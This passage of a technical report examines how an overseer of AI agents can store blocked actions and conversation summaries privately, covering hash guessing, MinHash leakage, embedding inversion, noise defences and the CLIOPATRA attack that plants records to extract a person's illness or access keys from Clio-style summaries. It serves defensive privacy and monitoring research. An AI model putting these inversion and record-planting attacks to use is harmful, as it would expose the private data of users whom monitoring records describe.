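The last term is the uncertainty about the wording once the standard form is known. If all the possibilities in the example are equally likely, the original text has about 50 bits of uncertainty, of which 40 come from the wording and the time and only 10 from the standard form. Converting text to the standard form therefore helps the memory match more repeats, but it also lets an attacker test more possible originals with each guess.

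Hashing fields separately makes their contents easier to guess. If a record has one hash for the recipient and another for the file, and each field has a million possible values, an attacker needs at most two million guesses to recover both. With a single hash of both fields, it could take a trillion.

### What a hash shows without any guessing

Equal actions have equal hashes, so anyone who can read the stored hashes can see how often and when an action occurs, and which accounts share it. The most frequent hash in a coding agent's memory probably represents a routine command such as a test run. A rare hash that appears in two accounts within a minute suggests that the same person or program is behind both, which may interest an overseer or someone who steals the hashes.

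The FTC objects to hashing as a privacy measure mainly because hashed data can still be traced to a device or person. In 2015 it brought a case against Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers by the identifying numbers of their devices. Nomi hashed the numbers before storing them, but each device kept the same hash and so remained traceable. In another case, the FTC alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook and knew that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook could have done so by hashing its own users' addresses and looking for matches, without trying every possible address.

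Even a code that many people share can become identifying over time. Google's FLoC, a now-abandoned advertising scheme, put browsers with similar histories into large groups and gave advertisers only the group's code. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (Turati, Kubicek and colleagues, 2023) cites an emulation of FLoC in which the sequence of codes was enough to identify 95% of devices after four weeks.

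The FTC's 2024 statement is a staff blog post, not a rule. The staff were addressing companies that call hashed data anonymous, and they accepted that hash functions have valid uses in security. European courts have considered a slightly different question, whether coded data is anonymous for a particular holder. The National Law Review describes an EU case about comments from shareholders and creditors whose names an agency had replaced with codes. The court held that the data could count as anonymous for a recipient with no means of identifying the people. On appeal in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice also accepted that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

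A partner that receives plain hashes of guessable actions would probably fail that test, because it can identify people by guessing. It would have a stronger case if the hashes depended on a secret it didn't have.

### Salts and secret keys

A salt is a random value that the software adds to the text before hashing and stores with the hash. If each record has a different salt, identical actions no longer have identical hashes, and an attacker has to repeat the search for every record. Recovering a million hashed phone numbers would then take about 12 days instead of one second. Salting gives almost no protection to an action with only 1,000 plausible targets, because the attacker needs at most 1,000 guesses per record.

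Giving each record its own salt also makes lookups slow, because checking one new action against a million records means hashing it a million times, once with each salt. A single salt for the whole memory keeps lookups fast and makes ready-made lists of hashes useless, but a thief who steals both the salt and the table can test guesses as fast as if there were no salt.

Deliberately slow hash functions, which websites use for passwords, are another option. If each hash took a tenth of a second, one processor would need 32 years to try every phone number, but only 100 seconds to try 1,000 folders. The overseer would also have to wait a tenth of a second to check each action.

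A secret key gives better protection. The usual construction, HMAC, mixes a key *k* with the text *x* and hashes twice:

HMAC(*k*, *x*) = H((*k* ⊕ *c*₁) ‖ H((*k* ⊕ *c*₂) ‖ *x*)).

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. Nobody can test a guess without the key, even if there are only a few possibilities. Looking up an entry in the table is as fast as before.

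| What the memory stores | Can a thief of the table test guesses? | Do equal actions look equal? | Can another organisation match its records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hashes with one shared salt | Yes, if the salt is there too | Yes | Only with the salt |
| Hashes with separate salts | Yes, one record at a time | No | Only slowly, with all the salts |
| HMAC codes, key kept elsewhere | No | Yes | Only with the key |

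HMAC gives little protection against an insider who can ask the system to compute codes, although the operator can limit and log such requests. HMAC also doesn't hide how often an action was sent, when it was sent, or which accounts sent the same one. Using a different key for each customer hides links between customers, but it also prevents the overseer from seeing that forty accounts belonging to different customers have sent the same action.

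If the operator starts a new key every month and destroys the old one, nobody can test guesses against the old codes, even under a court order. The drawback is similar: new actions can't be matched to old refusals unless the operator still has the text and can compute new codes from it. When organisations share a list, anyone who has the key can test guesses against everyone else's records.

### Fingerprints let an attacker guess piece by piece

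A guess at the content behind a SHA-256 hash matches only if it is exactly right, but with a near-duplicate fingerprint, a partly right guess produces a partial match.

With a 64-bit SimHash, the code for an unrelated guess differs from the stored code in about 32 bits. For A, the deletion of `/data/customers` in the running example, the code for a guess of `/data/customers_tmp` would differ in only about seven. An attacker can so refine a guess step by step, keeping each change that reduces the number of differing bits.

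MinHash is more revealing for short texts. Each value in a signature is the smallest hash of any shingle in the text, so anyone who has the signature and knows the hash functions can test whether the text contains a given shingle. If the shingle's hash is smaller than the stored minimum at any position, the text can't contain it. If the hash equals the stored minimum, the text almost certainly contains it.

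How much this reveals depends on the number of shingles, *n*, and the number of values in the signature, *k*. Each shingle in the text has a 1/*n* chance of supplying any one value, so the attacker can confirm it with probability

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*.

A shingle that isn't in the text has the smallest hash of the *n* + 1 candidates with probability 1/(*n* + 1) at each position, and the attacker can rule it out with probability

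1 − (1 − 1/(*n* + 1))^*k*.

Command A contains 27 different triples of characters. With a signature of 100 values, an attacker could confirm about 98% of them and rule out about 97% of the triples that A doesn't contain. An alphabet of 40 characters allows only 64,000 triples, so testing each one against all 100 values takes 6.4 million hashes, or less than a thousandth of a second. Neighbouring triples overlap by two characters, so the attacker could join the confirmed ones into most of the command.

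Long texts are safer. For a script with 2,000 shingles, the attacker could confirm only about 5% of them. Longer shingles also help. There are about 260 trillion possible runs of nine characters, and about 61,000 of them would match any given 32-bit value by chance, so the attacker would need a list of likely phrases instead of trying every run. Fingerprints of short commands are also poor at finding reworded repeats, so there is little reason for an action memory to store them.

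Turati and colleagues tested this attack on a proposed system for studying traffic, in which each checkpoint in a city stores a MinHash signature of the vehicles that have passed it. Using 30,000 taxi trips in Porto, 7,744 simulated checkpoints and 200 hash functions, they checked which checkpoints each vehicle could have visited. On average, they narrowed the possibilities to 806 checkpoints, about 10% of the map, although a typical trip passed only 26. Some trips were much more exposed, and in one example only two routes remained possible.

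Their attack on the SimHash codes in FLoC is less convincing. The researchers used lists of watched films in place of browsing histories. A generative model produced plausible lists, and an optimisation program picked films from each one so that the selection had the same 15-bit code as a target user's list. About 28% of the selections contained more than a tenth of the target's films. However, the model alone, without access to the code, reached that level about half the time. Matching the code raised the share of correct films from about 9% to 12%, but most of the success came from knowing what people usually watch. The test used only five target users. A longer code could reveal more, because the number of bits limits how much information it can contain.

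A secret value in the hash functions, like the one Blacklight uses, prevents outsiders from testing shingles, but it doesn't hide which records resemble each other. Someone who can send an action through the system and then read the table can see which stored records are similar to that action.

Noise can provide a more formal guarantee. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any output *O* and any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one person,

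Pr[*M*(*D*₁) = *O*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*M*(*D*₂) = *O*].

Ordinary MinHash can't meet this condition. If the person with the smallest hash leaves the dataset, the old value goes from certain to impossible. Versions with added noise meet it for a single signature, but Turati and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the guarantee still holds when a system combines many signatures, as an action memory does all the time.

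### Can software rebuild a picture from its hash?

Researchers have tested reconstruction most directly on perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that match near-duplicate images. Online platforms use them to find copies of known illegal pictures. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) trained a generative model on 1,000 celebrity photographs paired with their hashes. They then tested whether the model could reconstruct a new face from its hash alone. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015.

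Pictures recreated from hashes showed features such as hair colour, hair length and face shape for all four hash functions in the study. The researchers concluded that operators should protect such hashes almost as carefully as the images. PDQ, one of the four functions, is the basis of Take It Down, a service that helps people remove intimate pictures taken of them as minors. The service told users on its website that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash.

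The measurements are weaker than the examples suggest. Hawkes and colleagues scored each reconstruction by hashing it and counting how many bits matched the hash of the original. With PDQ, the average agreement was between 53% and 61%. Two unrelated strings of random bits also agree on about half their positions, though Hawkes and colleagues argue that even a score of 50% means half of the image's features are correct. With a simpler hash, the averages ranged from 66% to 96%, but some of that agreement may come from features that most portraits share.

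Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their attempts to reconstruct images from hashes failed on a varied set of photographs. They had some success with handwritten digits and celebrity faces, but only from PhotoDNA, whose hashes have 1,152 bits against PDQ's 256. Even then, the rebuilt faces were not recognisable.

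Both studies suggest that regular material is easier to rebuild, because the model has already learned roughly what the answer looks like. Actions in a standard form are very regular, so in this respect they are closer to portraits than to a varied set of photographs. Attackers may also learn more about the hash function itself. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function whose outputs match PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. According to CyberInsider, the researchers could use this description to recover recognisable shapes from a hash.

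Madden and colleagues propose flipping some of a hash's bits at random. Flipping 10% was enough to make faces rebuilt from the hashes look quite different from the originals. But flipping 10% of a 64-bit SimHash would make an exact repeat of A differ from its own record by about six bits. That is almost as many as the harmless clean-up of `customers_tmp` differed by before any bits were flipped.

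### Comparing records without handing them over

Two organisations may want to know which blocked actions they have both seen without showing each other the rest. Private set intersection allows this. One version works as follows:

1. Each organisation turns its actions into numbers with the same hash function. The first raises every number *h* to a secret power *a*, and the second raises its own to a secret power *b*. They use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out the power from the result.
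2. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
3. They compare the final numbers. Equal actions match because (*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a*, while the rest look random.

Neither side can test guesses on its own, because checking a guess requires the other side's secret exponent. A dishonest partner can still add a million guesses to its own list and see which ones match, so the organisations must limit how many entries each can submit. They must also agree on a standard form for entries.

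The method is much slower than looking up a hash. If each operation takes a tenth of a millisecond, one pass through a million records takes under two minutes, but a pass through a billion takes more than a day. Hawkes and colleagues recommend private set intersection for Take It Down, where platforms hold billions of images and each user submits only a few. They knew of no protocol that fitted this case and left designing one to future work. An overseer could compare its list with a partner's every night, but probably not before every action.

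This version finds only equal records. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) instead compares perceptual hashes while they are encrypted, which is meant to keep the hashes hidden even after a data leak. That would suit near-duplicate matching, though computing on encrypted data is usually far slower than on plain data.

Hiding the list also makes it harder to check what is on it. In 2021 Apple proposed using private set intersection to look for known abuse images among photos that users uploaded to its cloud. Critics objected that a government could pressure Apple or its partners into adding other pictures, and users could not find out. Apple dropped the plan. A shared memory of blocked actions would raise the same concern if a partner could add entries that nobody else could read.

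## How much of the original text can be recovered from stored embeddings?

An attacker can often recover most of the words in a short English sentence from its embedding, and sometimes all of them. Code has proved harder to recover, but it isn't safe. Companies sometimes store embeddings in place of text because people can't read them, and assume that nobody can turn them back into text. An operator who deletes the text of blocked actions but keeps the embeddings may still hold much of what they meant to delete.

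### How inversion works

Like a near-duplicate fingerprint, an embedding shows how close a wrong guess is. Embedding inversion uses this to rebuild a text step by step:

1. A language model that has learned from pairs of texts and embeddings writes a first guess.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the same encoder that produced the stored embedding.
3. A second model reads the guess, its embedding, the stored embedding and the difference between the two, and writes a better guess.
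4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the guesses stop getting closer.

In symbols, if φ is the encoder and *e* the stored embedding, the attacker wants the text

*x̂* = argmax cos(φ(*x*), *e*) over all texts *x*.

Trying every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ texts of 32 tokens. The difference between a guess's embedding and the stored one makes the search feasible by showing how to revise the guess. An embedding also has more than enough capacity to encode the text, since 32 tokens take at most 480 bits and an embedding of 768 32-bit numbers has 24,576.

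Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced this method, Vec2Text, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). They recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from the embeddings of GTR-base, a public encoder. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the published models and got 94%. The table shows how much depends on the effort and the length of the text:

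| Encoder and text length | Search | Exact, original study | Exact, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 1 revision | 0% | 1% |
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 50 revisions | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 50 revisions, several guesses in parallel | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, 32 tokens | 50 revisions, several guesses in parallel | 60.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, 81 tokens | 50 revisions, several guesses in parallel | 8.0% | 8.1% |

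The drop from 60.9% to 4.8% occurred because the rerun used an inversion model that Morris and colleagues had trained for texts of up to 128 tokens. They never released their model for 32-token texts. An inversion model evidently works badly on texts of the wrong length. At 81 tokens, few texts were recovered exactly, but the guesses still shared most of their tokens with the originals.

Seputis and colleagues also tested 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three strengths. They recovered 36% of the weak passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the strong ones from the OpenAI embeddings, but none from GTR-base. The results show that some embeddings preserve spelling as well as meaning, since a password such as `mafia4` has little meaning to preserve. Each password was embedded on its own, so the test doesn't show whether one inside a long command could be recovered.

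### Prose, health questions and code

The fullest comparison of different kinds of text is *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026). Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text on 8.8 million web passages for three encoders: GTR-base, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. Training took about 770 GPU-hours. They then tried to recover 800 samples of each of five kinds of text, all 60 to 80 characters long. They counted a recovery as exact if it matched the original apart from capitalization and stray spaces.

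| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| The general instructions, reworded | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

When prose wasn't recovered exactly, the recovered text was usually close to the original. On a measure of similarity in context with a maximum of 100, every kind of prose scored above 87 with every encoder, while code scored between 47 and 68.

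The snippets were Python, JavaScript and SQL, the closest of the five kinds of text to what an action memory stores. A stronger attack might recover more than one command in ten. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five revisions and followed one guess at a time, and in the 2023 study, following several guesses in parallel more than doubled the recovery rate. The inversion models Elaasar and Lopes used were also trained on web passages. An insider with a log of real tool calls could train on those instead and would probably recover more.

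Tool calls may also be easier to recover than code because they are more repetitive. Health questions were recovered most often, and Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may be part of the reason, though they didn't test this. Calls in a standard form are even more repetitive. However, a model can produce a stock phrase without using the embedding, and the study didn't compare its reconstructions with guesses made without one. The parts that vary, such as the folder, the recipient or the amount, matter most for privacy, and the study didn't measure how often those were recovered. Exact match is also a stricter test than an attacker needs, since a reconstruction that gets the verb wrong but contains `/data/customers` still reveals the important part.

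An attacker who already knows the format of a call doesn't need inversion. They can write down the likely calls, embed each one and look for the closest match to the stored embedding. In training, the researchers' software processed about 1,200 texts a second with GTR-base. At that rate, trying a million folder names would take 14 minutes, which is far slower than hashing them but still practical.

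### Attacks with less to go on

Training Vec2Text takes millions of texts with their embeddings. Later methods need far fewer, and some need none. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no advance training and no leaked texts. It uses an ordinary language model to propose candidates for the next word, and a second encoder of its own to estimate which ones fit the stored embedding. It sends only the most promising candidates to the real encoder and uses the results to improve the estimates.

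The reconstructions are rough. For text-embedding-3-small, they scored 38 out of 100 for single-word overlap and 17 for word-pair overlap. The scores were almost the same on medical abstracts as on web passages, so the method doesn't depend on knowing the topic. Vec2Text scored much lower in the same test, but Kim and colleagues gave it only 1,000 training pairs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform for an attacker with more data.

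Limiting access to the encoder might hinder most of these methods, because they query it repeatedly during the attack. However, Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describes a model that reconstructs the text from the embedding without embedding each guess. Keeping the choice of encoder secret may not help much either. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identified a search system's encoder just by comparing the documents the system returned with those that known encoders would return. That attack requires a public collection of documents, so it wouldn't work directly on a private memory that returns only verdicts.

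Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, assume an attacker who has stolen embeddings but has none of the texts and can't run the encoder. Their software, vec2vec, uses the similar patterns in which different encoders arrange texts to learn to translate the stolen embeddings into those of an encoder the attacker does have. In one test, it picked the right match from 8,192 candidates for 92% of texts after training on a million stolen embeddings, for 81% after training on 50,000 and for 1% after training on 10,000. A small memory of blocked actions would therefore be safe from this version of the attack, but a record of everything a busy system does would be vulnerable.

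Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 company emails and reconstructed text from the results. Depending on the encoders, up to 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email, as judged by a language model using a low standard. One email about an expense report awaiting approval came back as a garbled phrase about an "upcoming expense statement". Even that reveals too much for a user who wants to keep the subject of an email private.

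### Learning a fact without rebuilding the text

An attacker may want only one fact, such as whether a record concerns a particular illness. Anyone with the encoder can embed the name of the illness and rank the stored records by similarity to it, which is the same kind of search an action memory uses to find earlier cases.

Jha and colleagues picked the ten most likely of 2,673 disease labels for each translated embedding of a patient record. At least one label was correct for 9% to 36% of records when the two encoders came from different base models. When the encoders shared a base model, comparing the embeddings without translating them produced a correct label for up to 98% of records.

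*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attack recovered sensitive words from embeddings of clinical notes. Without protection, the attack recovered the patient's sex in 88% of cases, symptoms in 83%, diseases in 70% and age in 58%. Sex is easy to guess, so the rates for symptoms and diseases are better evidence of how much the embeddings leak.

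### Adding noise

The most common defence adds random numbers to each embedding before storing it. Differential privacy, the limit described earlier on how much one person's data can change an output, gives this a precise meaning. Its local version applies to each record separately and lets the probability of any result differ by a factor of at most e^ε between any two texts. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. Taken literally, the condition would ruin an action memory, because the embedding of a deletion would have to look much like that of a weather query. Researchers therefore usually weaken it by multiplying ε by the distance *d* between the two embeddings. For a method *M*, any two texts *x* and *x*′ and any set of outputs *O*, the condition becomes

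Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^(ε*d*(*x*, *x*′)) Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *O*].

With ε = 10, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 2.7 when the distance is 0.1, but by a factor of up to 22,000 when it is 1. The weaker version therefore hides small differences and leaves large ones visible, which is nearly the opposite of what an overseer needs. The memory has to preserve the small difference between deleting `customers` and deleting `customers_tmp`, while the user may want to hide the large difference between a medical record and an invoice.

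Three studies measured both recovery and retrieval on FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. In the table, "light noise" means a small fixed amount of noise with no stated ε, and the retrieval score runs from 0 to 1. The studies measured recovery differently, so rows with different starting values aren't comparable.

| Defence | Recovery without it | Recovery with it | Retrieval without it | Retrieval with it |
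|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding each number to 8 bits | 38.5 | 16.0 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Light noise | 85.4 | 39.2 | 0.261 | 0.259 |
| Decoy queries | 85.4 | 21.7 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| Noise with ε = 20 | 77.4 | 55.7 | 0.336 | 0.322 |
| Noise with ε = 10 | 77.4 | 35.2 | 0.336 | 0.217 |
| Noise with ε = 10, aimed at sensitive words | 77.4 | 31.6 | 0.336 | 0.235 |

Seputis and colleagues tested rounding against an inversion model trained on unrounded embeddings. Rounding seemed to have almost no downside, but an attacker who trained on rounded embeddings might regain much of the lost accuracy, because 768 8-bit numbers can still hold over twelve times as many bits as a 32-token text needs.

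Light noise also seems to do little harm to search. In the test by Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, each embedding has length 1, and noise changes each of its 768 numbers by about 0.01. Together these changes move the embedding by about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28, which is enough to disrupt a model that tries to recover the text from the whole embedding. But a search measures only how far the embedding points towards the query, and the noise in any single direction is still only about 0.01.

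That helps matching, but it also means light noise hardly hinders someone who tests a list of guesses, since each test is also a search. Noise of 0.01 can still cause matching errors. If two stored actions have true similarities of 0.98 and 0.96 to a new one, noise of this size puts them in the wrong order about 8% of the time. Such close pairs are rare in retrieval tests but common in an action memory.

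Tsai and colleagues found further evidence that sentence reconstruction is too easy a test for a defence. With ordinary noise at ε = 5, the share of sensitive words that Vec2Text recovered from a set of short sentences fell from 60% to 7%. The share recovered by a much simpler model, which only predicts whether a given word is present, fell from 53% to 19%. Kim and colleagues likewise report that standard noise defences don't effectively stop their method.

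Noise also becomes less protective if the software adds a fresh amount each time an agent repeats an action, because averaging 100 noisy copies of the same embedding cuts the noise to a tenth. Storing one noisy version and reusing it avoids this, but then anyone who can read the stored embeddings can see which actions were repeated, as they can with hashes.

### Protecting only what is sensitive

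The last row of the table comes from a method by Tsai and colleagues that adds more noise to the numbers in an embedding that sensitive words affect, and less to the rest. The owner of the data lists the sensitive words, such as names or diseases, and the software finds the affected numbers by comparing sentences with and without those words. In clinical notes at ε = 10, the attack recovered the patient's sex in 28% of cases, compared with 43% when the noise was spread evenly.

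The gain on FiQA was only a few points. An action memory also often has to match the sensitive words themselves. If the operator protects the names of folders and recipients, the software will be less able to identify which folder an agent tried to delete.

*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) instead trains a network to choose the direction of the noise. On four sets of texts, almost none of the original wording could be recovered, and software could still sort the protected embeddings into categories with 75–79% accuracy, compared with 63–73% with ordinary noise and 86–99% with no protection. Recognising a particular action is much harder than sorting texts by sentiment or topic, so the protection could reduce matching accuracy more.

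A more ambitious defence trains a network to convert each embedding into a new one that holds less information about the wording. *Eguard* (Liu, Yao and colleagues) reports that, for question retrieval with one encoder, this cut the score for recovered words from 98 to under 4, while two methods based on differential privacy left it at 22 and 24. It also reports that the converted embeddings kept more than 98% of the original performance across the tasks tested. These are the best figures of any defence here, but what the network keeps depends on the task it is trained on. An overseer would have to train it on reworded repeats and lookalikes, and nobody has reported how well that works.

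### Secret transformations and decoys

Another idea is to change every embedding in a secret way that keeps the similarities between them intact. The simplest version multiplies them all by a secret number. Feng and colleagues point out that this achieves nothing, because an attacker can remove the secret number by rescaling each embedding to length 1.

A secret rotation is harder to undo and doesn't affect cosine similarity. But an attacker who knows the texts behind 768 suitably varied embeddings can work out the rotation with ordinary algebra, and anyone who can send actions through the system and read the results can collect such pairs of texts and embeddings. The rotation also preserves the distances between records, and vec2vec, which doesn't need those pairs, relies on that kind of pattern. *DeepInvert* (2026) studies a related defence, which uses secret randomness to disguise the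 embeddings of single tokens inside a language model. An attack model trained on one imitation of the defence did poorly on the real one, but training on several imitations, each with different randomness, improved it substantially.

Feng and colleagues use decoy queries instead. For each document, a language model writes queries that someone might use to find it. The database stores the embeddings of ten of these queries, in random order, instead of the document's own embedding, and a separate table links them to the document. An attacker who inverts one of these embeddings gets a query about part of the document.

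Across ten collections, the average word overlap between the recovered text and the original was 0.91 with no defence, 0.40 with light noise and 0.27 with decoys. The average retrieval scores were 0.43, 0.43 and 0.42, respectively. When the attacker knew about the decoys and tried to piece the document together from them, the overlap rose to 0.34, which removed about half of the decoys' advantage over noise.

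This method is probably a poor fit for commands. One of the ten collections consists of short questions from the website Quora. The task is to find the same question in other words, which is much like finding a reworded repeat. The decoys for that collection together contained 80% of the original words, the highest share in any collection, and the retrieval score fell from 0.91 to 0.85. A command such as `delete_folder /data/customers` has even fewer aspects to divide up, and a query that could find it would have to mention deleting customer data.

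### Encryption and access

Encryption avoids the trade-off between privacy and matching, but it takes more computing time. Ordinary encryption protects the embeddings if a disk or backup is stolen, and the software decrypts them to search them. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compare embeddings without decrypting them, so even the company that hosts the database can't read them. The similarity scores stay almost exactly the same.

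Encryption slows the search. Comparing a new action with a million stored embeddings of 768 numbers each takes 768 million multiplications, or roughly a tenth of a second on an ordinary processor. If encryption made each multiplication a thousand times slower, the search would take nearly two minutes, which is acceptable for a nightly review but not for an agent waiting to act. Searching only the nearest cluster would be faster, but the choice of cluster would reveal something about the action to the server.

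Encryption doesn't protect against people who hold the key or are allowed to query the memory. Any memory that can match a reworded repeat also lets them test guesses about what it contains. The operator can make this harder by limiting and logging queries, and by returning only whether there is a match, because a similarity score would show whether each guess is closer than the last.

Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings access controls and retention periods that suit the original text. Staff who may not read an agent's messages shouldn't be able to download the embeddings either, and an operator who promises to delete the messages after 30 days should delete the embeddings by then too. An operator who wants only long-term trends can delete the embeddings after clustering and keep summaries of the clusters, though summaries can also expose people.

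## Do cluster summaries protect the people whose records they summarise?

A cluster summary usually hides individuals from people who only read it, but it gives less protection against someone who can also add records to the collection. Suppose an operator deletes the records of the forty agents that each removed a customer's folder, and keeps a one-line summary stating that agents for many accounts deleted customer folders that day. Staff can read the summary without learning whose folders were deleted. But a model wrote the summary from descriptions of the records, and may have included private details. The steps that prevent this also tend to hide rare events.

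### How Clio summarises conversations

The best-documented system of this kind is one that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works, and Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Anthropic designed it for conversations, but the same steps would work for agents' actions:

1. A model reads each conversation and describes one aspect of it, such as the task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out personal details, so that names don't reach the later steps.
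2. The software embeds these short descriptions and groups them with k-means, so that the later steps deal with groups and not with single conversations.
3. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, so that no summary describes just one or two people.
4. A second model reads a sample of the descriptions in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
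5. A model rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. The software removes any that could identify a person or a small group, such as a business with 15 employees.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

They also used a model to measure how much private information remained after each step, starting with 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the short descriptions and none of the cluster summaries. The model was right on 98% of a difficult test set, but with a 2% error rate it can't measure a rate of 1.5% very precisely. It looked for details that identify someone, so a description of a 47-year-old man with lung cancer would probably pass, although it could tell a neighbour who recognises him something new.

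### Finding misuse

Anthropic has also used Clio to find people who break its rules. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but staff investigated, found that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Tamkin and colleagues report that simple string matching would have missed several of the attempts that Clio grouped.

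Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful and often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation.

For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to accounts, though only a small number of authorised people can see them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that the system never analyses a specific individual's behaviour, which fits the research runs but not the safety runs.

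A summary can also harm people by making them look worse than they are. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the instructions for writing summaries slightly favour titles that clearly describe harm. Ordinary legal guidance can end up labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". About 3% of conversations also don't clearly belong in their cluster. Anthropic doesn't automatically penalise accounts based on a cluster alone, which seems wise given these errors.

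### Summaries that quote

The simplest way for a summary to leak something is to quote it. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. It planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings, called canaries, in about 60% of the conversations. It then clustered the conversations, summarised each cluster using quoted examples, and searched the summaries for the canaries.

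| | Quoting, no protection | With a minimum size and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters published | 54 | 32 |
| Published clusters that contained canaries | 52 | 32 |
| Summaries that leaked a canary | 50 | 0 |
| Canaries leaked | 51 of 1,835 | 0 of 1,699 |

The protected version dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postal code or a canary. Because the software was set up to recognise the format of the planted strings, the count of zero is hardly surprising. Mehta also counted only exact copies, so a summary that revealed someone's illness in other words would not have been counted as a leak.

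Mehta didn't test the two protections separately, but the counts indicate that the size minimum wasn't the one that mattered, since a large cluster doesn't protect a person whose words the summary quotes. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries, and only two of the original 52 had not leaked. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 would still have leaked with the size minimum alone.

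The drawback of the minimum was that it removed 41% of the clusters. Those clusters held only about 7% of the canaries, and so probably about 7% of the conversations. Most of what it hid was uncommon behaviour.

### CLIOPATRA: planting records around a target

Clio's summaries don't quote conversations, and its instructions forbid personal details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could still extract a chosen person's illness. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and added artificial medical chats as targets. The outsider knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. The outsider planted records that would join the target's cluster, so that it reached the minimum size with only one real person in it.

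The researchers tried this on 100 targets with four families of models. The attack gave an answer only when it found a disease in the right summary:

| Models running Clio | Targets for which the attack gave an answer | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

A language model that guessed the disease for the same targets without seeing the summaries was right only 16–24% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen models. Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude, so the 17% figure is a better guide to Anthropic's own system. With only 17 answers, Claude's true precision could be as low as about 84%, which would still be a serious leak for the people affected.

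The attack becomes much harder as the collection grows, so a large collection protects most of the people in it, but not all. In a separate test with the Claude models, in which the adversary knew five symptoms, the attack gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 other conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The few answers it gave in the largest collection were all correct.

Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's final privacy check separately. The checking model rejected none of the 163 summaries, across the four model families, from which they had extracted the disease. It gave more than half of them the highest privacy score, on the grounds that ages, symptoms and illnesses are general information. A disease without a name attached can count as anonymous on Clio's scale, which may also explain why Tamkin and colleagues found so little private information, while in the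 CLIOPATRA tests a Claude model left the disease in 49 of 100 short descriptions.

The attack also works on secrets that an agent might handle. In another test, each of 100 users asked for help building an app and included an access key. The adversary knew the company's name and the type of app, and recovered 56 of the keys. The first model had left out the other 44. Each request told the model to keep the key exactly as written, which probably made the key more likely to remain after the first step.

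### The dispute over Anthropic's pilot

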